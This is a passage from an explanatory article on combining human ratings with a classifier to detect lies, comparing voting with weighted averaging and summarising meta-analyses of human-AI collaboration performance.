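A vote counts only which side of the threshold each judgement falls on. Suppose a person rates a statement 45 out of 100 for deception, and a classifier gives it a 90% probability of being a lie. In a vote, the two disagree, so a second person decides. Averaging the two scores gives 67.5, so the verdict is "lie" without a second person. The classifier has more influence on the average verdict because its score is further from the threshold.

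Averaging human and classifier scores requires both scales to mean roughly the same thing. In Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment, the human ratings were widely spread but nearly uninformative, while the classifier's more useful scores were bunched near 50. In an equal average, the human ratings would often outweigh the classifier's scores.

By a rough calculation, averaging the human ratings and classifier scores with equal weight would give an AUC of about 0.65, compared with 0.75 for the classifier alone. With the best possible weights, the human ratings would count for almost nothing and the AUC would stay at about 0.75. This calculation assumes that both ratings and scores follow bell curves of equal width for lies and truths, and that their errors are unrelated.

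Averaging could help if the human ratings were better. Ratings of detail in the alibi experiments had an AUC of about 0.72. If such ratings were combined with those of a classifier with an AUC of 0.75 on the same statements, and the two sets of errors were unrelated, the best weighted average would have an AUC of about 0.81. At the best threshold, accuracy would rise from about 68% for the classifier alone to about 74%. This gain is nearly as large as the tie-break vote's, but averaging needs labelled statements to set the weights, and the gain would be smaller if people and the classifier both respond to detail.

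No published study seems to have averaged people's ratings with a classifier's probabilities to detect lies. Kleinberg and Verschuere came closest, but when they combined the two, people adjusted the classifier's score, so the judgements weren't independent. Their public data include ratings from people who worked alone, so somebody could test averaging on those 325 statements without recruiting new judges.

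### The pattern in other tasks

Combining people with a better machine can also worsen performance on tasks other than detecting lies. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.23).

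The average covers two opposite effects. The combination did better than either people or the AI alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and identified birds in photographs. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. On the birds, people with advice were right 90% of the time, more than either people alone (81%) or the AI alone (73%). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. Most people can't reliably spot fake hotel reviews, so they can't tell when the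 AI is wrong about one.

The tie-break vote leads to a similar conclusion, although nobody has to assess the AI's advice. Keeping judgements independent can't make up for people having little information to contribute. If people are right 55% of the time and the machine 73%, the formula gives 66%, which is lower than the accuracy of either the machine or the advised readers.

The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of giving explanations or showing the AI's confidence. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update from October 2026, covers only generative AI and almost entirely different experiments. It again found that people and AI together beat people alone (g = 0.53) but not whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). In the update, gains over people alone were larger in experiments with explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only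 an association, because those experiments may differ in other ways. AI programs did the update's searching and data extraction, with only small checks by the researchers.

Lai and Tan's results suggest how explanations could help people judge more accurately than they do alone, but no more accurately than the machine. The shaded words raised accuracy mostly by getting readers to follow a classifier that was usually right. If the classifier had usually been wrong, persuading readers to follow it would have lowered their accuracy.
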